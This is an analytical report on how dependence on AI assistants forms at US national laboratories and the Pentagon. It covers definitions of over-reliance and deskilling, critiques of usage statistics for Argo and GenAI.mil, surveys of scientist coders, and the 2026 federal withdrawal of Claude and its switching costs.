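# Dependence on AI tools in scientific and defence laboratories: how quickly it forms and what oversight it requires

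## Dependence on AI tools and the laboratories that use them

In July 2025 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, made the AI assistant Claude available to its entire staff, about 10,000 people according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise use* (2025). The laboratory's dependence on Claude can be judged by what those people could still do without it a year later. This matters in practice because President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, as FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported.

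Assistants of this kind run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce more text. Since 2024, research laboratories have given them to tens of thousands of employees, and the US Defense Department has given them to more than a million. Saying that a laboratory "depends" on its assistant may mean that staff use it a great deal, that they believe it when it is wrong, that they have forgotten how to work without it, or that the institution can no longer switch it off without disrupting its work. These are separate conditions, and evidence of one is easily mistaken for evidence of another.

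### Four meanings of dependence

*Adoption* means that people start using a tool. A laboratory can establish it from login records, but these don't show whether anyone could do without the tool. Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has an internal chatbot called Argo. *Generative AI Uses and Risks for Knowledge Workers in a Science Organization* (Wagman, Dearing and Chetty, 2025) reports that Argo's logs record the user's name, the time, the model and its settings, and the length of each question and answer, but none of the text. Such a log can show that a chemist asked Argo forty questions in March, but not whether the answers were right or what she did with them. Argonne designed Argo to keep no text so that sensitive material would stay private, so the logs lack the evidence needed to study anything beyond adoption.

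*Reliance* means acting on a tool's output in a given task, and is not in itself a problem. *Over-reliance* means accepting output that is wrong, and is measured by the share of wrong outputs that users accept. Wagman and colleagues point out that this concern goes back to early automation, such as aircraft landing systems. *Under-reliance* is the opposite error, measured by the share of right outputs that users reject. Both measures require someone who already knows which outputs are wrong. A laboratory's IT department usually lacks this knowledge, unlike an experimenter who planted the errors.

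Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the over-reliance and under-reliance rates. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A physicist who accepts every answer has 90 right answers and an over-reliance rate of 100%. Her colleague rejects five of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones, then redoes all 14 correctly by hand. He has 95 right answers, an over-reliance rate of 50% and an under-reliance rate of 10%, but he has spent time redoing nine answers that were already right. Whether his caution is worth the extra time depends on how much harm an undetected error would do.

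An operations manager at Argonne told Wagman and colleagues that her team had collected 313 responses about a safety incident and used Argo to help identify the themes in them. To find out whether the team over-relied on Argo, someone would have to read the responses, list the themes that Argo got wrong, and count how many of those the team accepted.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the evidence warrants, and so to follow its errors or fail to notice them. Over-reliance also has other causes. Someone in a hurry may not check the advice, and someone working outside their own field may check it carefully and still miss the mistake. A warning on the screen might help against bias or haste, but it can do little for someone who lacks the knowledge to recognise the error.

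*Deskilling* is the loss of the ability to do or judge a task unaided, after a period of doing it with a tool. To show it, a researcher must test the same people without the tool before they receive it and again some months later. A comparable group that never had the tool should take both tests too, since skills also decline or improve for other reasons. A laboratory might ask a physicist who has let an AI assistant write her Fortran for a year to find a fault in a simulation code without it. A recruit who never learned Fortran because the assistant was already there has not been deskilled by this definition, but the laboratory still has someone who can't do the task unaided.

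Deskilling is a danger when people lose the skill they need to tell whether a tool is right. Some other skills can be lost with little harm. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) describes a contest between IBM punch-card machines and people with desk calculators, which Nicholas Metropolis and Richard Feynman arranged at Los Alamos in 1943. The two teams were level for two days, then the people tired and the machines pulled ahead. Presumably few physicists at Los Alamos could do that work by hand today, but this doesn't harm the laboratory, because a second machine can check the first one's sums.

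*Operational dependence* means that an organisation cannot remove a tool without losing output, time or capability. The direct way to measure it is to remove the tool, either permanently or for a two-week drill, and record which work is late or not done at all. A division that drafts its safety reports with an assistant could count how many miss their deadline when staff write them unaided. Part of the loss may be *switching cost*, the work of replacing one tool with another: rebuilding workflows, obtaining security approval and retraining staff. High switching costs make it hard for a laboratory to leave its supplier, and a second contract can reduce this difficulty. It does not help if staff can no longer work without any assistant, even if the laboratory can change suppliers within a week.

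These conditions can occur separately. A division may keep all its skills and still be operationally dependent because its managers cut posts or set earlier deadlines, assuming the tool would be available. A scientist who opens the assistant once a month may accept every wrong answer it gives her. The conditions also develop at different speeds. A director can switch on accounts in an afternoon, and over-reliance is possible from the first wrong answer. Deskilling happens after a period of use, and operational dependence grows as people build their routines around the tool.

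### What is unusual about a national laboratory

The US national laboratories are the Department of Energy's 17 research laboratories. The government funds them and contractors run most of them. Argonne, a fairly typical one, employs several thousand people. Its science divisions run experiments and publish papers, and its operations divisions manage finance, buildings, computing, security and a fire department. Livermore and two New Mexico laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia, work mainly on nuclear weapons. These three belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for the weapons.

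Secrecy most obviously sets these laboratories apart. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* notes that classified weapons systems are on networks with no outside connection. A scientist on such a network cannot consult another company's chatbot for a second opinion, and the laboratory cannot bring in a replacement without a security review. Rules also govern unclassified work. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* reports that when Livermore adopted Claude, staff had to wait for a version accredited under FedRAMP High, a demanding federal security standard for cloud services, before they could use it on unclassified data at that level.

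Results can be hard to check. The laboratories' supercomputers simulate nuclear reactions, weapons effects and the decay of materials at a scale that CSIS calls unmatched elsewhere, and the simulations yield measurements that nobody had before, so there may be no published value to compare them with. Even in open science, checking a model's output depends heavily on what the user already knows. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* (2025) describes a test day at which Russell Bent, an applied mathematician, had a model write code for natural gas networks and compared the results with his own earlier implementations. Kipton Barros, who works on theoretical physics, valued the models as a quick way to learn about fields outside his own, but added that the reliability of their output "remains a concern". Bent was well placed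 to catch an error, but a scientist who uses the same tool to enter an unfamiliar field has less knowledge to check it against, and if the subject is secret as well as specialised, she may have very few colleagues to ask.

Mistakes at these laboratories can have severe consequences. Sandia has to ensure that the parts of a nuclear weapon and its delivery vehicle "work together flawlessly", according to AFCEA's *Sandia Leans Into Artificial Intelligence*. Anthropic says Livermore's uses of Claude include analysing data for the centre that responds to nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological releases into the air.

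In the spring and summer of 2024, Wagman and colleagues surveyed 66 Argonne employees and interviewed 22 of them. The employees mainly sought help with emails, reports and code, where they could easily verify the result. Many hoped for a tool that would extract findings from the scientific literature and other large bodies of text, but they held back because they feared invented answers. Errors are harder to see in this use, which was the one they most wanted. In their written answers, 29 of the 66 raised reliability as a concern and 14 raised over-reliance, but these counts do not show how often either problem occurred. Argo ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo at the time, a model now several generations old, and better models may since have reduced both the fear and the restraint.

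### Chatbots, commercial assistants and agents

The tools differ in what users may type into them and in how much happens before users see a result. An internal chatbot looks much like ChatGPT but sits behind the laboratory's own login. Argo passes no conversations to OpenAI. Sandia staff may put sensitive unclassified questions to SandiaAI Chat, for which the laboratory set up its own instance of ChatGPT in Microsoft's Azure cloud instead of buying a corporate licence (Sandia Lab News, 2025). Both chatbots are internal in their interface and custody of data, but their underlying models came from OpenAI, so a laboratory with its own chatbot may still depend on an outside supplier.

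A commercial assistant is the supplier's own product, provided under an enterprise contract. Livermore's staff received Claude with Anthropic's audit logs and access controls, and could include hundreds of documents in a single query. Such features attract people, and three of the Argonne respondents preferred the commercial tools even though they thought the laboratory's were safer. Argonne seems to have moved some way in this direction. In August 2025 Ask Sage (2025), a company that sells an AI platform to government, announced that Argonne had started with a chatbot of its own but had since adopted Ask Sage's product as the preferred tool for the whole laboratory. This is the vendor's account, and Argonne had evidently not given up Argo, because two months later Argonne National Laboratory (2025) advertised a talk by Argo's technical lead on turning it into a broader AI service.

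An *agent* uses tools to carry out tasks of several steps, rather than only answering questions. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee connected Google's AlphaEvolve to their supercomputer Frontier, where it generates variants of existing scientific code for them to test. Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist there, told MeriTalk that work that could take months or even years had shrunk to days (*Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*). Experts still review the code before it goes into use. A chatbot's user reads each answer as it comes, but these experts receive the product of many intermediate choices and must either judge it as a whole or retrace the steps from a record.

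The usual safeguard is a *human in the loop*, meaning that a person must review or approve an AI output before it takes effect. Arcee AI (2026), which is developing a research system called Genesis-Science-1 with the Energy Department, promises that people will approve decisions about safety, security, publication and the use of resources, and that the system will record the prompts, tool calls and code changes of every run. These safeguards are still only planned, and the value of human approval depends on how carefully the person reviews the output. Designers can try to encourage careful review with a *forcing function*, a feature that makes users think before accepting advice, for instance by requiring them to give their own answer first.

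The distinction between chatbots and agents is already slight. A team at the UChicago Data Science Clinic added small agents to Argo, so that an employee can upload internal documents, enter a research question and receive a literature review in four sections. She may not notice that she has switched from a chatbot to an agent, although she now has much more to check.

### Deployments since 2024

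- **January 2024.** Argonne opens Argo to its whole staff. insideHPC's *How GenAI Is Changing Work at a National Lab* (2025) calls it the first internal generative AI interface at a national laboratory. Argonne's later seminar notice puts the launch in December 2023.
- **May 2024.** Sandia introduces SandiaAI Chat, the first tool of its kind in the nuclear weapons complex.
- **January 2025.** OpenAI agrees to put its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, as Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported. On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that the model o3 was running there on a classified network, for use by all three weapons laboratories.
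- **July 2025.** Livermore extends Claude from a pilot to all its staff.
- **November 2025.** President Trump launches the Genesis Mission, which involves all 17 national laboratories.
- **December 2025.** The US Defense Department opens GenAI.mil, a portal to commercial AI models for its military and civilian staff.

All of these are American and were shaped by American rules on secrecy and procurement. Switching costs may be quite different in a British or European laboratory.

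The Genesis Mission, the most ambitious of the six, aims to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade (Department of Energy, 2025). The executive order, as quoted in COSSA's *Trump Administration launches AI-focused ‘Genesis Mission’*, calls for a platform that uses federal datasets to train scientific models and create agents that "test new hypotheses" and "automate research workflows". In July 2026 the department showed a recorded demonstration of the platform. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*, users choose among models through a single gateway and do not have to wait for procurement.

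A gateway of this kind should make it easier to move from one model to another, but the productivity target increases dependence. A laboratory that plans on AI doubling its output becomes operationally dependent on AI even if none of its scientists lose any skill. Suppliers also contribute much of the access. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) names Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic among the companies providing resources. Laboratories that build their routines on contributed credits will need another way to pay if the contributions stop, and Darío Gil, who directs the mission, has already described it as "limited by funding" in an interview for FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

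## Usage records and surveys on how quickly tools are taken up

The Genesis Mission's productivity target depends on scientists using the tools, and the evidence on that point is fairly good. Argonne and the Defense Department have released counts of users, and several research groups have surveyed scientists about their habits. People often took up the tools quickly, but the counts measure different things, and reporters have misread some of the best-known ones.

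### Argonne in 2024

Wagman and colleagues counted the employees who used Argo in each month from January to August 2024. The total never reached 10% of the staff, but it rose by 174% between February, the month after launch, and August. This is an average growth rate of about 18% a month, at which the number of users doubles in a little over four months.

Wagman and colleagues give a slightly higher rate, 19.2%, because they average the monthly increases instead of compounding them. When growth is uneven, the average is always higher than the compound rate. Argo's monthly growth ranged from almost nothing to nearly 47%. A month of 47% growth followed by a month of none averages 23.5%, but two months of 21% growth would add the same number of people.

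Neither rate could have lasted, because a group that started at 10% of the staff in August 2024 and doubled every four months would have outnumbered the whole laboratory before the end of 2025. The doubling time describes an early stage, when most employees had not yet tried the tool. Operations staff had fewer users than the scientists at first, but their number tripled, while the number of scientists using the tool rose by 158%.

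The logs also miss much of the AI use at Argonne because they cover only Argo, so the monthly count is a lower bound on total use. Staff working off site needed a secure connection to reach Argo, but anyone with a browser could use ChatGPT. Of the employees who answered the survey, 82% had tried ChatGPT and 67% had tried Argo. A safety manager told the researchers that outside tools were obviously attractive because they could do so much more. One manager in a science division used ChatGPT instead of Argo, but only with data that raised no security concerns.

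The survey has the opposite bias. Wagman and colleagues advertised it on mailing lists and at presentations, received 80 responses and kept 66. The law forbids paying federal employees for taking part during their work, so respondents were unpaid, and people interested in AI were the most likely to answer. Of the 66, 94% had some familiarity with language models, and 19 (28.8%) agreed that such models had become an essential part of their workflow. The share among all Argonne staff was almost certainly lower. The statement also covered language models in general, so someone who had never opened Argo could agree with it. "Essential" is a strong word for some uses. Several interviewees used the tools to make an email friendlier or more formal, which they could presumably still have done by hand.

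Fourteen respondents (21%) raised over-reliance unprompted, in reply to an open question about ethical concerns. Participants who felt they understood the technology worried about colleagues who might not, but not about themselves. One had watched "very smart researchers" try to verify information with a language model as though it were a search engine. If users tend to see over-reliance only in other people, asking them whether they rely too much on AI will produce reassuring answers whether or not they do.

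These figures are a baseline for 2024. Argo's model was already out of date because OpenAI had released GPT-4, and Argonne upgraded it only after the study ended. The doubling in four months shows how fast a voluntary tool with a weak model spread among several thousand people who had better ones at home.

### Counting the users of GenAI.mil

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave its staff much less choice. On 9 December 2025 they logged in and saw a pop-up message that read "I want YOU to use AI". A senior Army official said in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) that people in the office had wondered whether someone had hacked their computers. *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), published by the Pentagon's own news service, reports that others suspected a cybersecurity test. Posters and an email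 from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then confirmed that the tool was real and that he expected everybody to use it. The department announced that AI had reached every desktop in the Pentagon and at American bases around the world, with Google's Gemini for Government as the first model.

The number of users passed one million within 30 days, according to *AI and the Future of Warfare* (Guo and Gil, 2026), a podcast interview with the department's chief technology officer, Emil Michael. That figure comes from the programme's publicity, but it is consistent with the 1.1 million "unique users" that a Pentagon official confirmed to DefenseScoop in February (*5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*, 2026). Michael reported over 1.4 million in his written testimony of 14 May, *On Science and Technology Posture* (2026). At the end of August the department reported 1.7 million, according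 to *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

These figures show that use rose quickly at first and then more slowly. About a third of a workforce of three million tried the platform in its first month. From February to August it gained roughly 100,000 people a month, so its monthly growth rate fell from about 9% to about 6%.

A count of unique users includes each person once and can never fall. Someone who clicked on the pop-up in December and never returned is still among the 1.7 million, whereas Argonne's monthly count would exclude that person from January. Part of the gap therefore comes from the different counting methods, but GenAI.mil would still be far ahead even after a generous correction.

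Many reports nevertheless described June's 1.5 million users as daily users. The description comes from a remark Michael made on 12 June at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) quotes him as saying that 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were "using AI every day". The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) reported this as 1.5 million daily users of GenAI.mil.

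Michael's earlier statements make that very unlikely. On 19 May he told senators that 1.4 million of the department's three million members "have used our GenAI tools", a figure that includes everyone who had ever logged in (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). His written testimony five days earlier also reported over 65 million prompts (questions or instructions typed into the system) in five months. That is about 420,000 prompts a day, and an average of 46 per user over the whole period, or about two a week.

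An average day up to mid-May could have had at most 420,000 users, even if each sent only one prompt. To reach 1.5 million daily users by June, traffic would have had to rise to at least three and a half times that average, and further if people sent more than one prompt a day, as most chatbot users do. Traffic had probably grown by then, but hardly by so much. Michael may have been including AI tools outside the platform, but more probably he gave the all-time count and mistakenly added "every day" while speaking.

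Reports are equally inconsistent about what the starting figure of 80,000 measures. The Next Web took it for the number of people on GenAI.mil at its launch. Fortune (2026) described it as the number of personnel using commercial AI tools in December 2025. On 20 May, however, the Department of War (2026) reported Michael as saying that the department had averaged about 80,000 AI users before he took the job nearly a year earlier. He similarly told the Senate that it was the number "before that", meaning before the platform existed. The figure is best read as a rough baseline for use of whatever AI tools the department had earlier.

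The department calculated its 1,775% increase in a year by dividing 1.42 million additional users by this baseline of 80,000. If the 80,000 were people active in a typical period, as the word "average" suggests, the calculation compares active users at the start with everyone who had ever logged in by the end. The increase was surely very large, but nobody outside the department can say how large.

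The share of the workforce using GenAI.mil depends on each source's headcount. The August figure of 1.7 million users is 57% of the three million people Quiroz-Gutierrez mentions and 49% of Michael's 3.5 million. CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), an essay for a Washington think tank, calls the 1.7 million "active users", without defining "active", and puts them at just over 42% of the total defence population, which implies about four million people. Its author, Joshua Marcuse, works for Google Public Sector, which supplies Gemini to the platform.

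As measures of deeper use, Marcuse also reports that users had created 100,000 agents and that the platform had processed over 11 million documents. For 1.7 million users, that is an average of six or seven documents each. If each agent had a different maker, about one user in 17 had built one. A minority probably work with the platform constantly, while a much larger number have looked at it a few times. An organisation's operational dependence would lie mainly with the minority.

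### Orders, a better model and clearer rules

Explaining the growth to his Hudson audience, Michael said that before GenAI.mil, staff did not know where to find AI tools or what to use them for, and the rules were unclear. The department then put Gemini on its unclassified network and circulated case studies of what colleagues had done with it. Staff already knew from private life what such a tool could do. The changes reached every part of the department within a few months of each other, so there is no comparison group that had only the better model or only the order, though the timing still allows some inferences.

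The order seems to account for most of the first month's uptake. A senior Army official told DefenseScoop that this launch attracted much more attention than earlier ones and came with a department-wide mandate, whereas earlier tools had felt more optional. Several troops DefenseScoop interviewed in December had never used any of the military's previous models. The services later added their own instructions. The Marine Corps sent a message to the whole force in January, and by February the Navy was calling GenAI.mil its "mandated platform". Uptake did not jump again, perhaps because most people who would respond to an order had already responded to Hegseth's.

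The department counted unique users who logged in, a number that rises when staff are ordered to do so. Such an order is much less likely to make them find the tool useful. Model quality matters more for that and affects whether people return, which a count of unique users does not measure.

Users disagreed about how good the tools were. The same Army official thought Gemini one of the best models, perhaps the best, the military had given its staff. A defence official familiar with the older systems said people were "furious" because GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, the Air Force's own chatbot, which was about to be shut down by the service. A reservist who used Gemini for 60-day training plans found the results fine but lacking the terms used in military doctrine.

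Gemini was on GenAI.mil from the first day, so The Next Web cannot be right to present it as the turning point after which use of a little-visited platform surged. A wider choice of models cannot explain the growth either, because the count had already reached 1.7 million when the department announced military versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August. Improvements in AI since Argo's launch may have helped, along with the two more years people had spent using chatbots at home.

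From the launch of GenAI.mil, staff were allowed to use it with controlled unclassified information, a category of sensitive but not secret material that makes up much military paperwork. About a week later, DefenseScoop's sources had seen no formal training and no comprehensive instructions beyond a ban on uploading personal data. The first million users cannot have been waiting for detailed rules, but permission to use the tool on ordinary documents may well have mattered to them.

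The growth in GenAI.mil's user count overestimates how many people took up AI because of the platform. Some personnel had already been using commercial chatbots for award packages, memos and performance reviews, and others had used NIPRGPT. Anyone who moves from these tools to GenAI.mil counts as a new user despite having used AI before. Argo's log, by contrast, underestimated how many people at Argonne were using AI at all.

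Some staff declined to use the tool. A senior enlisted leader in an Air Force unit complained that it had appeared one day without training or any answer to people's concerns. He decided not to use it until someone told him which tasks to use it for and how. "I don't feel forced to use it," he said. He knew other troops who doubted that it worked. By contrast, an infantry corporal had drafted his company's standard procedures with it and found that it covered points he had not thought of. He noticed that younger soldiers were more willing to try it than their leaders.

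At the end of August, at least 1.3 million people had never used the platform. Some must have refused, as the Air Force leader did, but others rarely sit at a desk or have no paperwork that a chatbot would speed up. The department has not published a breakdown.

### Scientists who write code

*A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (O'Brien, Parker and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence about people who hold back from using AI tools. It draws on answers from 868 scientists who program as part of their work, collected in July and August 2025 through professional networks and a University of Michigan mailing list. This was a convenience sample, made up of whoever chose to reply. Nearly all the respondents worked at universities, 331 were student research assistants, and only 21 worked at national laboratories.

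When survey respondents were asked how often they used generative AI for programming, the most common answer was "sometimes". About as many used it most of the time or always as had never tried it or had stopped using it. Students used it most. Less experienced programmers used it more often than experienced ones, but the correlation was weak (−0.12), and experience accounted for only 1% to 2% of the variation in how often people used it. A laboratory therefore has little basis for expecting its senior staff to avoid AI on their own.

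Most users worked with tools that their employers had not chosen. Of 609 users, 391 named ChatGPT as their main tool, and 32 named a custom tool provided by their organisation. Most worked in a browser window and copied code across. An employer's logs would capture little of this use, a problem Argonne also had a year earlier.

O'Brien and colleagues invited people who did not regularly use AI for programming to explain why, and 210 did so. The two most common reasons, with 45 mentions each, were ethical objections, often to the environmental cost, and a wish to build or keep their own skills. The next most common were doing too little programming to justify using AI (42), finding that it saved no time (41) and finding it inaccurate (40). Only ten mentioned privacy. The people most worried about deskilling thus seem not to become regular users, so a survey restricted to users would underestimate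 how common the worry is.

O'Brien and colleagues measured perceived productivity by asking scientists who use AI how far they agreed with nine statements, for example that they finished programming tasks faster with the tool, and averaging the answers. They expected inexperienced scientists, and those who seldom test their code or have others review it, to feel the greatest gains. Both groups did, but the two factors together explained only 4% of the variation. The best single predictor was the number of lines of generated code a person typically accepted at once, which had a correlation of 0.31 with perceived productivity and so explained about 9.6% of the variation by itself. People who accepted more than 100 lines at a time felt the most productive.

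One of the nine statements was about producing more lines of code, so the link might have been true almost by definition. When O'Brien and colleagues removed that statement and recalculated, the correlation fell only to 0.28.

The survey results suggest that scientists may judge their productivity more by how much code is generated than by how much of it they have validated. For example, a postdoc might paste in 150 lines of generated code, run them and have a plot within a minute. If the code converts the units wrongly, the plot may look just as convincing, and she will feel just as productive. She may also not know the usual ways to catch the error. Among the respondents, 191 were not familiar with any of the standard practices that the survey listed, such as version control (keeping a record of every change), testing and code review.

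However, the same numbers would appear if novices really do gain most from the help and know it. A few respondents also said they accept a long block of code as a starting point and rewrite most of it. The survey did not measure whether the code was correct, so it cannot give a rate of over-reliance. A correlation of 0.31 leaves over 90% of the differences in perceived productivity unexplained. The finding is a good reason to test accepted code for errors before drawing conclusions about the quality of scientific software.

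O'Brien and colleagues cite two other surveys that also found that AI use is common. In a nationally representative survey of academic scientists, 65% used AI tools in their research at least some of the time. In a 2025 survey at one large institute, 43.2% used AI to help write code. The first survey under-represents junior scientists, who may do much of the programming. All three surveys predate the coding agents of 2026, so today's figures are probably higher.

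Whether people check an AI tool's output seems to depend more on their confidence than on how often they use the tool. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers, who described 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI in their jobs. They reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI for a task, and more when they had more confidence in their own ability to do it. This fits the concern about scientists who enter an unfamiliar field with an AI assistant's help, since they have little confidence in their own ability there. But the workers rated their own thinking, and checking less is sensible if the tool is good at the task.

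The fastest recorded uptake is at the companies that make the tools. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic sells Claude and reported this figure itself. Its engineers also have strong reasons to use the tool, so laboratories will probably take up AI tools more slowly.

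The percentage is also easy to misread, because it doesn't show how much code engineers still write themselves. If engineers who used to write 100 lines a week still do, and Claude adds 400, its share is 80% and the engineers are keeping in practice. If they write 20 lines and Claude writes 80, the share is the same, but their practice has fallen by four fifths. The risk of deskilling is greater in the second case, while the burden of review is greater in the first, because the same people have five times as much code to read as before.

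### Whether users check, and whether they could stop

Michael's favourite example of time saved is a report to Congress, a 200-hour job that takes five hours when staff load the source papers into GenAI.mil. Any checking has to fit into those five hours. The people who used to compile the report presumably read the papers, so they had a fair chance of noticing a wrong number. A reviewer who first sees the material in the AI's draft has less to compare it with. The Next Web considers errors in such drafts a fairly low risk because a human reviewer can catch them, but notes that the Pentagon has published no error rates. Without those rates, nobody can tell how many errors reviewers catch or miss.

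Argo's logs could help a little. Argonne could use the times and lengths they record to identify users who receive 1,500 words and send their next question ten seconds later, too soon to have read the whole answer. But someone who waits ten minutes may have read it closely or left their desk, and even a close reader may still have missed the mistake. Asking people directly has its own problems, as shown by the Argonne respondents who worried only about their colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues did ask users how they evaluated the output, but left the answers out of their paper for length.

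Neither frequent use of a tool nor describing it as "essential" shows whether users could stop using it. A safety expert at Argonne had to run morning instrument checks through software whose text commands dated from the 1960s. He had no formal programming training, but with a language model's help he built an application in a couple of days. He now selects a chemical element and some settings, and the model writes the script that operates the old programs. This would appear in Argo's log as a handful of short requests each day. Without the model, his group could presumably return to typing the commands, as long as someone remembers them. But he told Wagman and colleagues that he could not have written the application himself without a great deal of time, and he might have trouble repairing it unaided if it broke.

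Michael told Congress that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise. Such an order normally runs to more than 2,000 pages, draws on the expertise of hundreds of senior staff officers and takes six to nine months. Nine writers finished this one in six weeks. If it was the usual length, each writer had to handle seven or eight pages per working day, which leaves time to read them. But nine people may not know enough about every subject in the order to recognise a mistake. If the corps now plans on having each order in six weeks, returning to the old method would make orders months late.

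## What happened when a tool was withdrawn

In 2026 several US agencies had to stop using Claude. The Department of Health and Human Services switched it off within hours, while the Pentagon took more than seven months. Officials and contractors told reporters what they had lost. Many of the people who lost Claude could use another company's model, so their experience is better evidence about dependence on one supplier than about dependence on AI.

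### From clearance to removal

Anthropic became the first AI company to pass the Pentagon's security checks for classified networks in late 2024, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Palantir, which builds data systems for the military, hosted Claude there. That partnership, which also included Amazon's cloud business, began in early November, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026) cites a June 2024 statement in which Anthropic already claimed to be first on classified government networks, though these may have belonged to other agencies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, but Claude was the only language model publicly known to run on the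 Pentagon's classified networks until early 2026.

The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. They had not agreed by the Pentagon's deadline of 27 February 2026.

That day President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months. Defense Secretary Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which bars its products from military systems and from contractors' military work. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, the BBC notes, so the Pentagon had to replace Claude while using it in a war.

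Hegseth designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company challenged the designations in separate courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation and the president's order, and civilian agencies began to restore access. The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reports that Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, exactly six months after the order. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the remaining designation by two votes to one, which let the Pentagon continue to exclude Claude. Anthropic then asked for a rehearing, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

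On 5 October, more than five weeks after the deadline, a Pentagon official told the BBC that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". The BBC found no clear reason for the delay. In November CNBC asked Emil Michael whether the department was using Claude at all. "Not for sort of war activities," he replied, nor for supply-chain work or anything Anthropic refuses to do. Other uses may therefore have continued, although the quotation comes from Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost on a minor website.

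### Conflicting accounts of the Pentagon's progress

Describing the removal of Claude to reporters on 10 September, Michael said that about 90% had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). He did not say whether the 90% referred to systems, users or amount of work. If offices moved the easy cases first, the remaining 10% may have depended most on Claude.

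He also said all the work on Maven Smart System had moved "months ago". Maven is Palantir's platform for organising intelligence, including satellite images and drone footage. The BBC's sources say Maven passed data to Claude and other models for tasks such as identifying possible targets.

Those sources, who included former defence officials and contractors, described a slower removal. They said the department was still using Claude the week before its October statement, for intelligence work and in operations against Iran. Several said Claude was embedded in Maven. If they meant it was still there in late September, they contradict Michael. But the BBC gives that date for the department's use of Claude in general and does not explicitly say when Maven stopped using it. Some parts of Maven may also have switched in the spring and others much later. Neither Michael nor the BBC's sources produced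 records. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had a reason to make the move sound easy.

Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former Pentagon official, told the BBC that the time it took showed that such tools "are not just plug and play". She is probably right, but technical difficulty accounts for only part of the seven months. In March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the tools then in use over Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). A cautious commander might postpone a software change during a war even if it took only an afternoon. Some offices also delayed on purpose because they expected the dispute to end.

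### Switching costs

Most of the losses people described came from the work of switching to another tool. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that installing a different model was simple, but replacing everything people had built around the old one was harder.

Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors about the withdrawal for a report that the Air Force Times republished. Two said Maven relied on prompts and workflows (automated series of tasks) that programmers had built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software. Other developers faced losing the agents they had made to search large amounts of data.

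Prompts and the programs built around them are hard to transfer to another model because each step in a workflow relies on a certain kind of output from the step before. For example, a prompt might make Claude return a table with the date in the first column, which a program then uses to sort the table. If another model puts the place first, the program fails or, worse, sorts by place. Someone has to find and correct each difference, and the person who wrote the original prompt may have left.

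Security approval can make replacing a tool take longer. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security and has helped the military adopt chatbots, told Reuters that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. If every use of Claude had needed that certification, the Pentagon could not have finished replacing it before February 2027. It finished in October, so either it hurried the approvals or most of the work was putting a new model into already approved systems. The Congressional Research Service notes that by 1 May the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to let eight other companies' models onto its classified systems. Saunders's estimate may still be realistic for an office that has to replace the whole system.

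Civilian agencies moved much faster. Less than an hour after Trump's post, health department officials announced that they would disable Claude, according to The Hill's *‘Nobody really knows:’ Pentagon clash with Anthropic throws agencies into limbo* (2026). Thousands of employees had a few hours to save their conversations and coding projects. One of the department's leaders said that "everybody's work was lost", and that a gradual withdrawal would have been merely annoying.

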